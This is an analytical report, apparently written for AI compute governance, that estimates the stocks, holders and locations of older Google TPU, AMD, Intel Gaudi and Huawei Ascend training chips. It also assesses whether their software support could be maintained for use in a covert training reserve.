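The best-known failure on Huawei's Ascend chips involved DeepSeek, one of China's leading AI developers. According to Epoch AI, DeepSeek tried to train its R2 model on Ascends but couldn't complete a training run, even after Huawei sent engineers to help, and went back to Nvidia. Epoch AI describes Huawei's CANN software as far less mature than Nvidia's CUDA and difficult to work with, although Huawei first released it in 2018.

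DeepSeek's failed training attempt used newer chips than the first Ascend 910, so it doesn't directly show what the older chip can do. But DeepSeek had strong engineers, current software and help from Huawei, and training still failed. An operator with older chips and less help should expect serious trouble training a large, modern model.

The problems don't seem to be permanent. Ríos and colleagues cite reports that DeepSeek trained its later V4 model on a mix of Nvidia chips and Huawei's Ascend chips, although DeepSeek hasn't confirmed this in its technical documents. It's unclear from the reports how much of the training ran on the Ascends. If a substantial part did, the software must have improved a good deal in about a year.

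Huawei has responded to such complaints by promising more mature software. Its plan, presented in a 2026 conference keynote, also includes faster chips and larger systems. Epoch AI thinks Huawei's CANN software could become competitive, because Chinese developers who are short of computing power have good reason to find and report its weaknesses. For now, Epoch AI says, these developers still choose Nvidia's hardware when they can get it.

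This feedback probably helps the first-generation chip less. Developers report problems on the machines they use, and Huawei has the most to gain from fixing chips it still sells. General compiler improvements may reach the 2019 chip, but faster kernels for newer chips may not.

### Keeping old software running

When a chipmaker ends support for a chip, it stops testing new software releases on it and stops fixing faults, but the last compatible release still works. A state that kept a complete copy of that release, from firmware to framework, could go on training as before. The copy would have to include the matching operating system and dozens of smaller packages, because a single mismatched part can stop the rest from working.

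JAX shows how quickly software versions can become incompatible. Developers can export a JAX program to a file and load it later, but version 0.11.1, from August 2026, cannot load files exported before January 15, seven months earlier. JAX's maintainers added this restriction because old files sometimes loaded and then caused obscure errors. An operator who kept the old files and the version of JAX that made them would avoid the problem.

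Only someone who controls the machines can freeze software this way. In 2019, Google Cloud removed three older versions of TensorFlow from its TPU service within five months. Customers can also lose access to the chips. On August 1, 2027, Google Cloud will end all access to Nvidia's T4, a chip from 2018, and customers won't be able to open even existing machines that use it. Google could keep using those chips itself.

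Frozen software gets harder to use as the surrounding equipment wears out. A replacement server may need a newer version of Linux than the old driver can handle. The software also misses later fixes, so its operator would have to find and repair faults alone, such as the one in an AMD math library that JAX's developers worked around in September 2026.

Software that could train PaLM in 2022 can still train the most important kind of model, though without the many refinements developers have made since. PaLM, like GPT-3, is a transformer, and Jouppi and colleagues report that transformers make up 74 percent of the work on Google's training TPUs in 2026.

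#### Who can change the code

An owner of the source code can modify the software as well as preserve an old version. Google has the complete source for its TPU software, so the public support tables don't limit what it could do with its own chips. If the US government had Google's cooperation, the end of public support for TPU v2 would hardly matter. China is in a similar position with Huawei and the Ascend 910. Huawei also promised in 2025 to publish CANN's source code, which would let other Chinese engineers maintain it.

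Unusually, most of AMD's ROCm is already open source, so a state could keep building it for the MI100 after AMD stopped, even if US export controls prevented AMD from helping. There is some precedent, since AMD notes that chips missing from its official list may still work with versions enabled by the user community. The firmware remains closed, but chips that already have working firmware can keep running without AMD's permission.

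Gaudi chips outside the United States would be the most exposed to a loss of support. Their owners could keep using Intel's last suitable release and modify the open driver, but they couldn't easily repair the compiler. The same would be true of any TPUs outside Google's control. Export controls can cut off updates and visits from engineers but can't remove software that a customer has already copied.

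### How much AI agents could help

AI agents can now write kernels and port large programs, so a state needs fewer specialist programmers than it would have a few years ago. There seems to be little public evidence of how well the agents do this for the oldest chips, such as Gaudi 1 and the first Ascend 910.

Writing kernels suits an agent well because it can check each attempt. It calculates the right answer with a slow but reliable routine on an ordinary processor, then runs the new kernel on the accelerator, compares the results and measures the time. It can repeat this thousands of times. It can also discover some undocumented properties of the chip, such as the fastest block size, by trying many sizes. But it needs a working compiler and some of the actual chips.

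Computers round numbers as they add them, so (A + B) + C can differ slightly from A + (B + C). Moving a model between Huawei's and Nvidia's chips changes the order of the additions, as Ríos and colleagues point out. When comparing results, the agent has to accept small differences while still catching real errors, and a tolerance that is too loose could let a faulty kernel through.

A software port can also contain mistakes that badly damage a model's performance without crashing it. Ríos and colleagues cite tests by Epoch AI in which one language model, GLM-4.6, scored from about 0 to 85 percent on the same science questions, depending on which company ran it. The model's parameters were identical, and the differences came from the companies' software, settings and hardware.

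Poor documentation makes all of this slower. Agents have seen far more public code for Nvidia's chips than for Ascend or Gaudi, and presumably make more mistakes on the less familiar ones. Outsiders may not know that some features exist. For example, TPU v2 contained a separate type of processor called SparseCore, which Google put into service in 2017 but didn't disclose until its 2023 paper on TPU v4. Google's own agents could read about such features in internal manuals.

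Another limit is that some faults appear only after long training. Fishman and colleagues' 8-bit run on Gaudi 2 failed only after about 200 billion tokens. At the speed of Intel's first 16-bit MLPerf entry, their 256 chips would need about two days to reach that point with a 7-billion-parameter model, and almost three weeks with a model ten times as large. An agent might write a correction within an hour and could test it quickly by restarting from a copy saved just before the failure, but finding the next fault of this kind would take just as long.

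AI agents would probably save the most time on AMD's chips, where they can read and change most of the source code and start from existing Nvidia programs. On the first Ascend 910, they could save months of work on kernels if Huawei gave them CANN's source code and its internal documents. They might not manage the rest of the job, since DeepSeek's training failed even with Huawei's engineers there to help. Without the compiler's source code, as on a Gaudi outside Intel's control, an agent could often work around a fault by rewriting the model or kernel but would struggle to repair the compiler.

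## How many TPU, AMD and Gaudi chips exist and who holds them

Nobody has published a full count of any of these chips. Google has never disclosed the size of its TPU fleet, AMD doesn't report sales by model, and Intel has apparently stopped reporting Gaudi revenue separately. Epoch AI's sales database starts too late to include most of the older chips. Any estimate has to combine other evidence, such as the number of pods Google says it has installed, its supplier's revenue and published descriptions of supercomputers.

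### How Epoch AI gets from revenue to chips

Epoch AI uses the same basic calculation for AMD's chips and Google's:

number of chips = revenue from AI chips × one model's share of it ÷ price per chip

Google kept its older TPUs for itself, so Epoch estimates TPU sales from the revenue of Broadcom, an American company that helps design the chips, orders them from TSMC and sells them to Google. Broadcom earned $12.2 billion from AI hardware in its 2024 financial year. Its managers said custom AI chips made up 65 to 70 percent of this, or $8 to 8.5 billion. Meta, the other main customer, spent about $1 billion, which leaves $7 to 7.5 billion for TPUs.

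The price of a TPU is also secret. Epoch estimates it by adding up the likely cost of the die, memory, packaging and other parts, then adding Broadcom's profit. If Broadcom keeps 60 percent of the price, a chip that costs $1,000 to make sells for $2,500. For the TPU v4, Epoch estimates a price of $2,700 to $4,500, with a median of $3,400.

AMD sells its chips openly but reports their revenue together with that of its server processors. Epoch starts from AMD's statement that its AI chips brought in more than $5 billion in 2024, then divides that revenue among chip models using launch dates and known orders. It prices the MI250X at $8,000 to $12,000. To account for uncertainty, Epoch repeats the calculation many times with different plausible inputs, and most of its 90 percent ranges span a factor of about two.

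Epoch AI's database begins in 2022 for Nvidia, 2023 for Google and 2024 for AMD, and it leaves out Gaudi. It covers only the last months of TPU v4 production and the last sales of the MI250X, and it misses the TPU v2, TPU v3 and MI100 entirely. Epoch has a good reason to leave out earlier years, because sales have grown so fast that the last two years would make up most of the world's computing power even if no chip ever wore out. But a treaty body looking for leftover chips would need data from those earlier years. Epoch also doesn't subtract retired chips, so even a complete series would show total production rather than the number of chips that still work.

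### Google's TPU v4

The best evidence from Google itself is a single word. Jouppi, Kurian and colleagues (2023), in *TPU v4*, write that Google has deployed "dozens" of TPU v4 supercomputers, including eight for customers of its cloud service. A full one has 4,096 chips. If "dozens" means at least 24 and fewer than 100:

24 × 4,096 ≈ 98,000 chips

99 × 4,096 ≈ 406,000 chips

This covers only what Google had installed by early 2023, and production continued until about the middle of that year.

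Broadcom's revenue allows a rough check. Boughedda, of the financial news site Investing.com, reported that the bank JPMorgan expected Broadcom to earn $2 to 2.5 billion from custom cloud chips, evidently in 2022. If Google had spent all $2.5 billion on TPU v4s at Epoch's lowest price, it would have received about 930,000. The true number must be lower, because the forecast also included chips for Meta and Microsoft and the first of Google's next generation.

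For 2023, the revenue has to come from a later forecast. According to *Broadcom has recently won Google's next-gen AI ASIC chip design*, JPMorgan expected TPUs to bring Broadcom more than $8 billion in 2024, an increase of 125 percent, which implies about $3.6 billion the year before. Epoch thinks that the TPU v4 dominated production in the first half of Broadcom's 2023 financial year, before the cheaper v5e replaced it. If a third to a half of the money went on v4s at the median price:

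$1.2 to 1.8 billion ÷ $3,400 ≈ 350,000 to 530,000 chips

TechInsights made a more widely quoted estimate that Google shipped 2 million TPUs in 2023, as reported in CRN's *Google Was The Third Biggest Data Center Processor Supplier Last Year*. That total covers every type of TPU, so it is little help in estimating the number of v4s. It also looks high, because dividing $3.6 billion by 2 million chips gives $1,800 each, which is below Epoch's lowest price for either the v4 or the v5e. TechInsights based its work partly on Broadcom's revenue, so its estimate isn't independent of the others.

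Neither revenue figure covers 2021, when TPU shipments began to grow quickly, according to TechSpot's account of TechInsights research. Overall, Google probably received between 100,000 and 1 million TPU v4s, and several hundred thousand seems more likely than either extreme. The full range is equivalent to 28,000 to 280,000 H100s.

### TPU v2 and v3

There is hardly any basis for estimating how many of Google's first two training chips, the TPU v2 and v3, exist. Google used 4,096 TPU v3s at once in its 2020 benchmark entry, so it had at least that many. The firmest minimum for the TPU v2 is one pod of 256 chips.

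Andy Swing, a Google engineer, recalled that the company expected to build fewer than 10,000 of its first TPU, the TPU v1, and ended up with over 100,000 (Gartenberg (2024), in *TPU transformation*). These chips could only run finished models, not train them.

The other number comes from Singular Computing's patent lawsuit against Google over the TPU v2 and v3. Singular claimed that its technology had saved Google about $1.6 billion, based on the assumption that Google would otherwise have bought 1 million off-the-shelf chips, according to Law360's *Google Settles Trial Over $1.6B AI Patent Claim*. The million is the number of those chips needed to match the TPUs' output, so estimating the number of TPUs from it would require knowing which chips Singular had in mind and how much slower it assumed they were.

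A reasonable guess is that there are tens of thousands to a few hundred thousand each of the TPU v2 and v3. Google relied heavily on these chips, and in 2019 it used the v3 both to train new models and to run finished ones. Even a large error in the v2 estimate would matter little, because 200,000 of them would equal only about 9,000 H100s. The same number of v3s would equal about 25,000.

### Whether Google has TPUs to spare

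In October 2025, Amin Vahdat, who oversees Google's AI infrastructure, said, "Our 7- and 8-year-old TPUs have 100 percent utilization." The quote is from *Surviving the AI Sprint*, a transcript published by the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz. Chips of that age date from 2017 and 2018, so he was presumably talking about the TPU v2 and v3. He added that users would prefer the latest generation but will take whatever they can get.

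If that is right, Google has no large pool of idle old TPUs in its data centers, and anyone who wanted them for a secret training run would have to take them from existing users. Some of those users' work is central to Google's business. In October 2022, recommendation models, which Google uses in advertising, search ranking and YouTube, accounted for 24 percent of the training on TPU v4s.

Vahdat may have meant that every working chip had a user, since the 100 percent probably doesn't mean that the chips were computing all the time. *AI infrastructure efficiency* (Huang and Patterson, 2026) reports that average utilization of the newer TPU v5e rose by 72 percent between October 2024 and January 2026, so it must have started at 58 percent or less. It would be odd if Google's oldest chips were far busier than that. If the chips were sometimes idle, Google could free some capacity by scheduling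 jobs more tightly. Vahdat's figure also leaves out any chips that Google had already unplugged.

Still, the remark is useful evidence of how long the chips last. Google's researchers assume a six-year life in their environmental accounting (Schneider, Xu and colleagues, 2025, *Life-Cycle Emissions of AI Hardware*). On that assumption, the first TPU v2s would have left service in 2023, but some were apparently still working two years later. Google's first TPU v4s are turning six about now, and the last will in 2029. Huang and Patterson's comparison of chips in January 2026 appears to include the v4, so at least some were still running then.

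#### Where the TPUs are

Ownership could hardly be more concentrated, since Epoch AI assigns every TPU in its estimates to Google.

The chips' locations are less clear. In 2023, all the TPU v4s that Google rented to cloud customers, about 33,000 chips in eight supercomputers, were in Oklahoma. Google had at least 16 more supercomputers for its own use and hasn't published a list of their locations. Its cloud service has also offered older TPUs from Iowa, the Netherlands and Taiwan, so some of the chips are outside the United States, though Google still holds them.

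Google says even less about what happens to TPUs after they leave service. Schneider and colleagues include emissions from "reverse logistics", the collection of old equipment for reuse, resale or recycling, but outsiders can't tell from this how many chips are handled in each way. Few buyers could use a discarded TPU without Google's boards, cables and software. The chips that matter most for a covert reserve are therefore those Google has retired but not destroyed, and only its internal records would show how many there are.

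### AMD's MI250X

The MI250X is much easier to count, because most of the known chips went to supercomputing centers that publish the number of nodes in their machines. Frontier opened with 9,408 nodes of four chips each. The other figures in the table, except Microsoft's, also come from the operators.

| Machine | Operator and location | Nodes × chips per node | MI250X chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier | Oak Ridge National Laboratory, Tennessee | 9,408 × 4 | 37,632 |
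| HPC6 | Eni, an energy company, Italy | 3,472 × 4 | 13,888 |
| LUMI | CSC, Finland's national computing center | 2,978 × 4 | 11,912 |
| Explorer-WUS3 | Microsoft, Arizona | 240 × 8 | 1,920 |
| Adastra | CINES, a national computing center, France | 338 × 4 | 1,352 |
| Setonix | Pawsey Supercomputing Research Centre, Australia | 192 × 4 | 768 |
| Dardel | KTH Royal Institute of Technology, Sweden | 56 × 4 | 224 |
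| **Total** | | | **67,696** |

Microsoft's number comes from the TOP500, a ranking of the world's fastest supercomputers, which gives the machine 445,440 "cores". The list counts 220 cores for each MI250X, and each of Microsoft's servers has eight of those plus 96 ordinary processor cores:

445,440 ÷ (8 × 220 + 96) = 240 servers

The three largest machines hold 94 percent of the chips in the table, and Frontier alone holds more than half. Even these counts can go out of date. Oak Ridge later expanded Frontier, and its user guide now lists 9,856 nodes. Frontier therefore has 1,792 more chips than the table counts, an increase larger than Adastra's total.

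HPC6 also provides a check on Epoch's method. At Epoch's prices, its chips would have cost $111 to 167 million, or 2 to 3 percent of AMD's 2024 AI chip revenue. That is consistent with Epoch's description of the MI250X as a minor share of sales in early 2024. This check is limited because HPC6 has only a fifth of the chips in the table, and AMD delivered most of the others before Epoch's AMD data series begins.

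Some buyers don't appear in public rankings. Microsoft announced in 2022 that its cloud service would use AMD's MI200 series for large-scale AI training, and it may have bought more than one cluster. Market figures allow for some unlisted chips, but not hundreds of thousands. In 2023, companies shipped 3.85 million graphics chips to data centers, of which 3.76 million were Nvidia's, according to TechInsights figures reported by Data Center Dynamics. That leaves about 90,000 for AMD and Intel together. Many of those may have been Intel's, because the Aurora supercomputer in Illinois, completed that year, contains 63,744 Intel graphics chips.

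A total of 70,000 to 150,000 MI250Xs therefore seems plausible, equivalent to about 27,000 to 58,000 H100s. Outsiders can already locate between half and nearly all of them.

#### The MI100

There are far fewer public records of the MI100. Oak Ridge used 144 MI100s in Spock, a small machine on which researchers prepared their programs for Frontier, but no large supercomputer seems to have used the chip. AMD sold it as a plug-in card that fits many ordinary servers, so neither the first buyer nor a later owner would need a specially designed machine.

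Chinese buyers also had longer to acquire the MI100. When the US government tightened export rules in August 2022, AMD said it would have to stop selling the MI250 to China but that the MI100 was unaffected. The MI100 remained legal to export until stricter rules arrived in late 2023, about three years after its launch. The number that went to China is unknown but probably modest, because AMD was a small supplier of AI chips at the time. However, buyers could have resold the cards individually.

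#### When the supercomputers close

Supercomputing centers usually replace their machines after five to seven years. Oak Ridge ran Frontier's predecessor, Summit, from 2018 to late 2024. Frontier opened in 2022, and in 2025 Oak Ridge said it expected the next machine, Discovery, to arrive in 2028. More than half of the known MI250Xs could therefore come out of service at about the same time. HPC6 is two years newer than Frontier and will probably run longer.

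Governments may sell retired supercomputers instead of destroying their chips. In 2024, the US government auctioned Cheyenne, a retired weather and climate supercomputer with 8,064 Intel processors, for about $480,000. A buyer of Frontier's cabinets would get liquid-cooled servers with the chips, boards and fast links already in place, but would still need a building with enough power and cooling to run them. The government's sale would leave a public record, but later resales might not.

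### Intel's Gaudi

Demand for Gaudi chips has mostly been weak, which limits how many can be missing. The clearest count for the first generation comes from Voyager, a research machine at the San Diego Supercomputer Center with 42 servers of eight chips each, or 336 in all. Amazon also rented out servers with eight Gaudi 1 chips each but never said how many it had.

The largest Gaudi 2 system Intel announced was a 4,000-chip supercomputer in 2023, with the startup Stability AI as its main customer. Intel's 1,024-chip benchmark entry the following year may have used part of the same machine.

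Sales figures give a rough upper limit. Intel hoped to sell $500 million worth of Gaudi products in 2024 and fell short, as Epoch AI notes. That June, Intel priced a set of eight Gaudi 2s with their circuit board at $65,000:

$500 million ÷ $65,000 × 8 ≈ 62,000 chips

Intel must have sold fewer Gaudi 2s than this in 2024, because it missed the target and part of the revenue came from the more expensive Gaudi 3. Sales in 2022 and 2023 are harder to bound. TechInsights estimated that all makers other than Nvidia and Google, including Amazon, Intel and AMD, shipped a total of 500,000 data center accelerators in 2023, but Gaudi's share was probably small. This evidence is consistent with total sales of tens of thousands of Gaudi 2s, and at most about 100,000.

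Gaudi chips are probably more scattered than MI250X chips, since cloud companies, laboratories and private firms all bought servers and few disclosed their locations. Some of the chips went to China. In July 2023, Intel launched a Chinese version of Gaudi 2 with 21 network ports instead of 24, sold through local server makers. The three missing ports normally connect each chip to other servers, so owners would have to link the servers through separate network cards, which would slow large training runs. New US export rules covered the chip from late 2023, so Intel had only a few months to sell it freely.

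Unsold stock is harder to trace than chips in customers' servers. In mid-2025, Intel disclosed that it had written off $361 million of Gaudi inventory. Written-off chips may still exist, since a write-off means only that the company no longer expects to recover what it paid for them. Intel had earlier hoped to sell 200,000 to 250,000 Gaudi 3s for about $3 billion, or roughly $13,000 each. At that value, the write-offs would correspond to about 27,000 chips. The true number could be higher, because companies value inventory at cost rather than sale price, or lower, because some of the inventory may have been unfinished parts. Most of this stock was probably Gaudi 3, which is too new to count among the older chips, but it shows how a search of sales records could miss thousands of working accelerators that no customer had bought.

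### How the stocks compare

The table gives the estimates in H100-equivalents, based on 16-bit speed. The ranges for the TPU v2, TPU v3 and Gaudi 2 are little better than guesses.

| Chip | Plausible number made | H100-equivalents | Main holders | Are the sites public? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TPU v2 | Tens of thousands to 200,000 or more | About 9,000 per 200,000 chips | Google | Few |
| TPU v3 | Tens of thousands to 200,000 or more | About 25,000 per 200,000 chips | Google | Few |
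| TPU v4 | 100,000 to 1 million | 28,000 to 280,000 | Google | About 33,000 chips in Oklahoma |
| AMD MI100 | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | Hardly any |
| AMD MI250X | 70,000 to 150,000 | 27,000 to 58,000 | Oak Ridge, Eni, CSC | Mostly |
| Gaudi 1 | Unknown | No published rating | Amazon, research centers | Few |
| Gaudi 2 | Tens of thousands to 100,000 | Up to 44,000 | Intel, cloud companies, private firms | Few |

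The high estimates for the older chips add up to about 400,000 H100-equivalents. Epoch AI estimates that the makers it covers sold about 20 million H100-equivalents of AI chips through 2025. The older chips would be about 2 percent of that total, or closer to 1 percent by Epoch's 8-bit measure.

The TPU v4 dominates both the total and its uncertainty. Its low and high estimates differ by about 250,000 H100-equivalents, more than four times the highest estimate for the MI250X. Better records from Google would therefore improve the count far more than finding every AMD or Intel chip.

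These stocks are also very unevenly divided between countries. The United States has Google's fleet, Frontier and probably many of the Gaudis, while most of the other known MI250Xs are in Italy and Finland. China had legal access to the MI100 and, briefly, to a restricted Gaudi 2, but there is no public evidence of a large Chinese stock of either.

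## How many Ascend 910 chips exist and where they were made

China's main stock of older non-Nvidia training chips is probably Huawei's first-generation Ascend 910. Huawei designed the chip in China, but TSMC made its compute dies in Taiwan. A teardown advertised in TechInsights' *Huawei Ascend 910 AI Processor Digital Floorplan Analysis* identified the manufacturing process as TSMC's N7+. Tom's Hardware's *Huawei reportedly acquired two million Ascend 910 AI chips from TSMC* dates production from 2019 to September 2020. TSMC should therefore have a record of every wafer, but neither company seems to have published a total.

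The production period was short. TSMC took no new orders from Huawei after May 15, 2020, and only finished existing ones during a grace period (Frumusanu, *TSMC Confirms Halt to Huawei Shipments In September*, 2020). Its president said that shipments stopped on September 15 (Caixin Global, *TSMC won't sell chips to Huawei in fourth quarter*, 2020). In 2024, TSMC maintained that it had supplied Huawei with nothing since then (Fortune, *TSMC cuts off customer secretly funneling chips to Huawei*, 2024), although Huawei later got dies for its second-generation chips through intermediaries.

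Even TSMC's wafer count would give only an upper limit on the number of finished chips, since Huawei may never have packaged some of the dies. Without that count, an estimate has to start from the chips' known users.

### From petaFLOP/s to chips

In 2021, Chinese cities began opening public AI computing centers that run on Ascend chips and rent time to local companies and universities. The cities advertise each center's size in petaFLOP/s, often shortened to "P". One petaFLOP/s is 1,000 TFLOP/s, so dividing a center's advertised size by the speed of one chip gives the number of chips.

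Wuhan's center opened in May 2021 and reached 200 petaFLOP/s after an expansion in February 2022, according to Lv and Guo (2023), in *华为昇腾*, a stockbroker's report on the Ascend business:

200 × 1,000 = 200,000 TFLOP/s

200,000 ÷ 320 = 625 chips

200,000 ÷ 250 = 800 chips

The first count assumes the fastest version of the chip, at 320 TFLOP/s, because CMC Microsystems lists a server with eight of these at 2.56 petaFLOP/s. The second count assumes 250 TFLOP/s per chip, based on Huawei's rating for a whole cluster. Huawei's *Atlas 900 Computing Cluster (model 9000)* gives a maximum of 1,024 petaFLOP/s, and its *Atlas 900 PoD* gives a maximum of 4,096 chips. Huawei's racks hold 64 chips each, so all of Wuhan's chips would fit in 10 to 13 racks.

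The conversion is wrong if the advertised figure isn't a 16-bit speed. A center that quoted its 8-bit speed, which is twice as high, would have half as many chips as the conversion gives. Some centers also have equipment for scientific computing or for running finished models, though Xi'an and the China–ASEAN center list theirs separately.

Lv and Guo's list includes both working and planned centers. The table includes nine that had opened or been completed by the end of 2022 and leaves out later phases.

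| Center | Opened or completed | PetaFLOP/s | Estimated chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wuhan | May 2021 | 200 | 625 to 800 |
| Xi'an | September 2021 | 300 | 938 to 1,200 |
| Zhongyuan | October 2021 | 100 | 313 to 400 |
| Chengdu | May 2022 | 300 | 938 to 1,200 |
| Nanjing | May 2022 | 40 | 125 to 160 |
| Hangzhou | May 2022 | 40 | 125 to 160 |
| Guangzhou | September 2022 | 99 | 309 to 396 |
| China–ASEAN | September 2022 | 40 | 125 to 160 |
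| Changsha | November 2022 | 200 | 625 to 800 |
| **Total** | | **1,319** | **About 4,100 to 5,300** |

Adding up the largest figure in every row of the same list, including targets for 2025 and beyond, would give at least 6,300 petaFLOP/s, almost five times the total for these nine. That would count Xi'an's center twice, because it appears again under "Future", which is part of its full name.

All nine centers probably opened with first-generation chips, since CSET doubts that Huawei marketed the second generation to outside customers before early 2023. Chongqing's center came into use in May 2023 with 400 petaFLOP/s, but CSET found that it used a server model built for the first generation. The center would add another 1,250 to 1,600 chips.

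### The Peng Cheng cluster

Peng Cheng Laboratory's Cloud Brain II, a research machine in Shenzhen, has almost as many chips as the nine city centers combined. It contains 4,096 Ascend 910s rated at 256 TFLOP/s each, according to *The Open Source Ecosystem and Data Sharing Security System* (Gao, 2020). Huawei and the laboratory used half of them to train PanGu-α.

This count needs no conversion, and it is consistent with the 2,048 CPUs Gao also lists. Huawei's standard server has four CPUs and eight Ascends, so both counts imply 512 servers.

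Judging by Shenzhen Daily's *Cloud Brain II to start computing test* (2020), Cloud Brain II moved into its building on September 15, 2020, the day TSMC stopped shipping to Huawei. The city centers opened one to three years later, so Huawei must have kept a stock of chips or dies for them. Huawei also stockpiled chips for mobile phone base stations, and TSMC shipped more than two million of these before the cutoff, according to an unnamed source in TechCentral's *Huawei outhustles Trump by stockpiling 5G chips* (2020).

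The known machines, including Chongqing's, contain about 9,500 to 11,000 chips. Smaller owners have others. HKUST(GZ), a university in Guangzhou, lists eight servers with 64 first-generation chips. A Beijing district and Huawei donated Ascend equipment to 21 companies and research institutions (China Daily, 2023), and Lv and Guo count 13 companies that build Ascend hardware under their own brands. Huawei's own data centers may hold more chips.

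### An upper limit from server sales

Market surveys cover these scattered buyers but don't count the Ascend 910 separately. The research firm IDC estimated that China bought $700 million worth of AI servers without graphics chips in 2022, 12 percent more than the year before (Li, *IDC*). This category includes Ascend servers.

Converting sales into chips requires a price. Huawei's is unclear, but Epoch AI calculates that Cambricon, a smaller Chinese chipmaker, earned about $6,380 per accelerator in 2024. If Huawei charged the same:

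$700 million ÷ 1.12 = $625 million in 2021

$625 million + $700 million = $1,325 million

$1,325 million ÷ $6,380 ≈ 208,000 chips

The true number is probably much lower. The category includes other companies' chips and servers for running finished models, and part of each server's price pays for other components. However, the calculation leaves out sales before 2021 and any chips Huawei kept for itself.

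TSMC could easily have made that many, so its capacity doesn't narrow the estimate. At 120 dies per wafer, even 200,000 chips would have needed only about 1,700 wafers if every die had worked. For comparison, SMIC can process about 20,000 wafers a month on its 7 nm lines, according to a think tank report summarized in TrendForce's *Huawei Reportedly Acquired Over 2 Million AI Chip Dies Manufactured by TSMC* (2025).

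Huawei probably made between 10,000 and 200,000 first-generation chips, and a few tens of thousands seems most likely. The full range is equivalent to about 2,500 to 64,000 H100s. The lower limit is fairly reliable because it is based mostly on specific machines. The upper limit could easily be wrong by a factor of two because it depends on another company's price from a later year. TSMC's records could provide a single maximum to replace this range.

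### Are the centers still busy?

The available evidence suggests the city centers were busy until at least 2023. *昇腾万里，力算未来* (Yin and Wang, 2023), another stockbroker's report, puts average use at about 90 percent in Zhongyuan, over 95 percent in Nanjing and over 85 percent in Chengdu. Wuhan's center was full when it opened and filled up again after its expansion. In July 2022, a Huawei manager made the same claim about the city centers in general, according to Huanqiu's *算力网络,AI先行,昇腾AI助力运营商数字化转型*.

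These figures come from people with an interest in making the centers look successful. They probably also measure how many chips customers had booked, not how heavily they were used. Some of the demand may have depended on subsidies. In 2023, Hangzhou announced it would spend 50 million yuan (about $6.8 million) a year to help smaller companies buy computing time, according to Strider and SCSP's *China's AI Infrastructure Surge* (2025).

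There is better evidence that the first city centers expanded than that they closed. Changsha and Xi'an each planned to reach 1,000 petaFLOP/s by 2025, which is five times Changsha's original size and about three times Xi'an's. Equipment added after early 2023 was probably second-generation or later, so dividing a center's current size by the speed of a 2019 chip would give a meaningless chip count. Strider and SCSP identified 106 working Chinese AI data centers and 101 announced ones by early 2025, so the first city centers are now a small part of the total.

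No city center seems to have announced that it was closing or that it was removing its first-generation chips. If a center replaced them, the old servers could go to a school, a reseller or a warehouse without the center's advertised capacity falling.

### The chips that SMIC makes

SMIC began producing the Ascend 910B in about 2022, which moved the manufacturing records into China and left Huawei dependent on a factory that has to discard many of its dies.

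Photographs described in Tom's Hardware's *Huawei's homegrown AI chip examined* show that the new die measures 666 square millimeters, compared with 456 for the TSMC-made original. That counts against CSET's suggestion that Huawei shrank the die to fit more on each wafer, since only about 80 would fit instead of 120.

Large dies also fail more often. In the simplest model, defects fall on the wafer at random, and a die works only if none of them hits it:

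yield = e^(−die area × defects per unit of area)

The think tank report summarized by TrendForce put SMIC's yield, the share of dies that work, at around 20 percent. For a 666-square-millimeter die, that implies about 0.24 defects per square centimeter. At the same defect rate, a phone chip of 100 square millimeters would have a yield of almost 80 percent. One wafer could therefore supply about 500 working phone chips or 16 working Ascend dies. Switching off damaged cores makes some defective Ascend dies usable, but the difference is still large. Patel, Kourabi and colleagues (2025), in *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp*, say SMIC gave only a fairly small share of its capacity to Ascend because phone chips made more business sense.

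Even so, SMIC could make many Ascend chips if the government told it to. At 20 percent yield, 200,000 working dies a year would take about 1,000 wafers a month, or a twentieth of the capacity that TrendForce reports. Patel and colleagues expected much higher capacity, with 45,000 wafers a month by the end of 2025 and 80,000 in 2027. Huawei is also building its own factories, so monitors could not rely on visiting SMIC alone.

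### Why the shipment figures disagree

Epoch AI has collected estimates of Ascend shipments from news outlets, financial analysts and the US Commerce Department. The table adds an estimate from the bank Mizuho, reported in Wccftech's *Mizuho*. The 910C, Huawei's main chip in 2025, combines two 910B-type dies in one package.

| Estimate | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Patel and colleagues | 507,000, mostly 910B | 152,000 910B and 653,000 910C |
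| Bernstein | 450,000 910B | 350,000 of each |
| 36kr | About 400,000 910B | None |
| Financial Times | 200,000 910B | None |
| Bloomberg | None | About 300,000 910C |
| Mizuho | None | Over 700,000 |
| US Commerce Department | None | 200,000 |
| Epoch AI's best estimate | 400,000 910B and 50,000 910C | 200,000 910B and 600,000 910C |

Part of the disagreement is about what to count. Epoch AI suggests the Commerce Department's low figure may include only chips made entirely in China. Mizuho's figure covers the "910a/b/c", so it may include some first-generation chips.

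The mix of models also affects the number of dies, because each 910C takes two. Patel and colleagues' total for 2025 is 15 percent higher than Bernstein's, but their figures imply 39 percent more dies (1.46 million compared with 1.05 million). Epoch AI gives more weight to Patel and colleagues because they explain their estimate in much more detail, while the other figures mostly come from press reports that don't describe the method.

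These totals don't show how much SMIC produced. Patel and colleagues estimate that Huawei obtained more than 2.9 million dies from TSMC through intermediaries. By their figures, the chips shipped in 2024 and 2025 needed only about 2 million dies, so SMIC could have made a large share of those dies or hardly any.

### Memory as the tighter limit

Dies are useless for training without high-bandwidth memory, and by 2025 the memory was harder for Huawei to get than the dies. Patel and colleagues estimate that Huawei had enough dies for 1,175,000 Ascends that year but enough memory for only 805,000.

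Most of that memory came from abroad. China had acquired about 13 million stacks of HBM, of which the South Korean company Samsung supplied 11.4 million. Seven million of these arrived in the month between the announcement of US controls in December 2024 and their enforcement. A 910C uses eight stacks:

13 million ÷ 8 ≈ 1.6 million chips

Patel and colleagues expected the Chinese memory maker CXMT to produce about 2 million stacks in 2026, enough for only about 250,000 chips. They predicted that Ascend production would fall that year.

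Huawei seems to have avoided the fall by changing the memory. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei will make 1.5 million Ascends in 2026, almost twice as many as in 2025. Half will be a version of the new Ascend 950 that uses slower, more plentiful memory and is designed mainly for one stage of running trained models. Only about 240,000 will use Chinese-made HBM. So without imports, China could make fewer chips suited to training than the total suggests. Huawei also replaced the two 666-square-millimeter dies with two of about 400 square millimeters, probably to improve the yield. At the defect rate above, 38 percent of the smaller dies would work, compared with 20 percent of the larger ones.

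Inspectors could also use memory sales to count the chips. Samsung should know how many memory stacks it sold to Chinese buyers, even if it doesn't know which chips they went into. This method will become less useful as CXMT's output grows.

### The older chips of a later agreement

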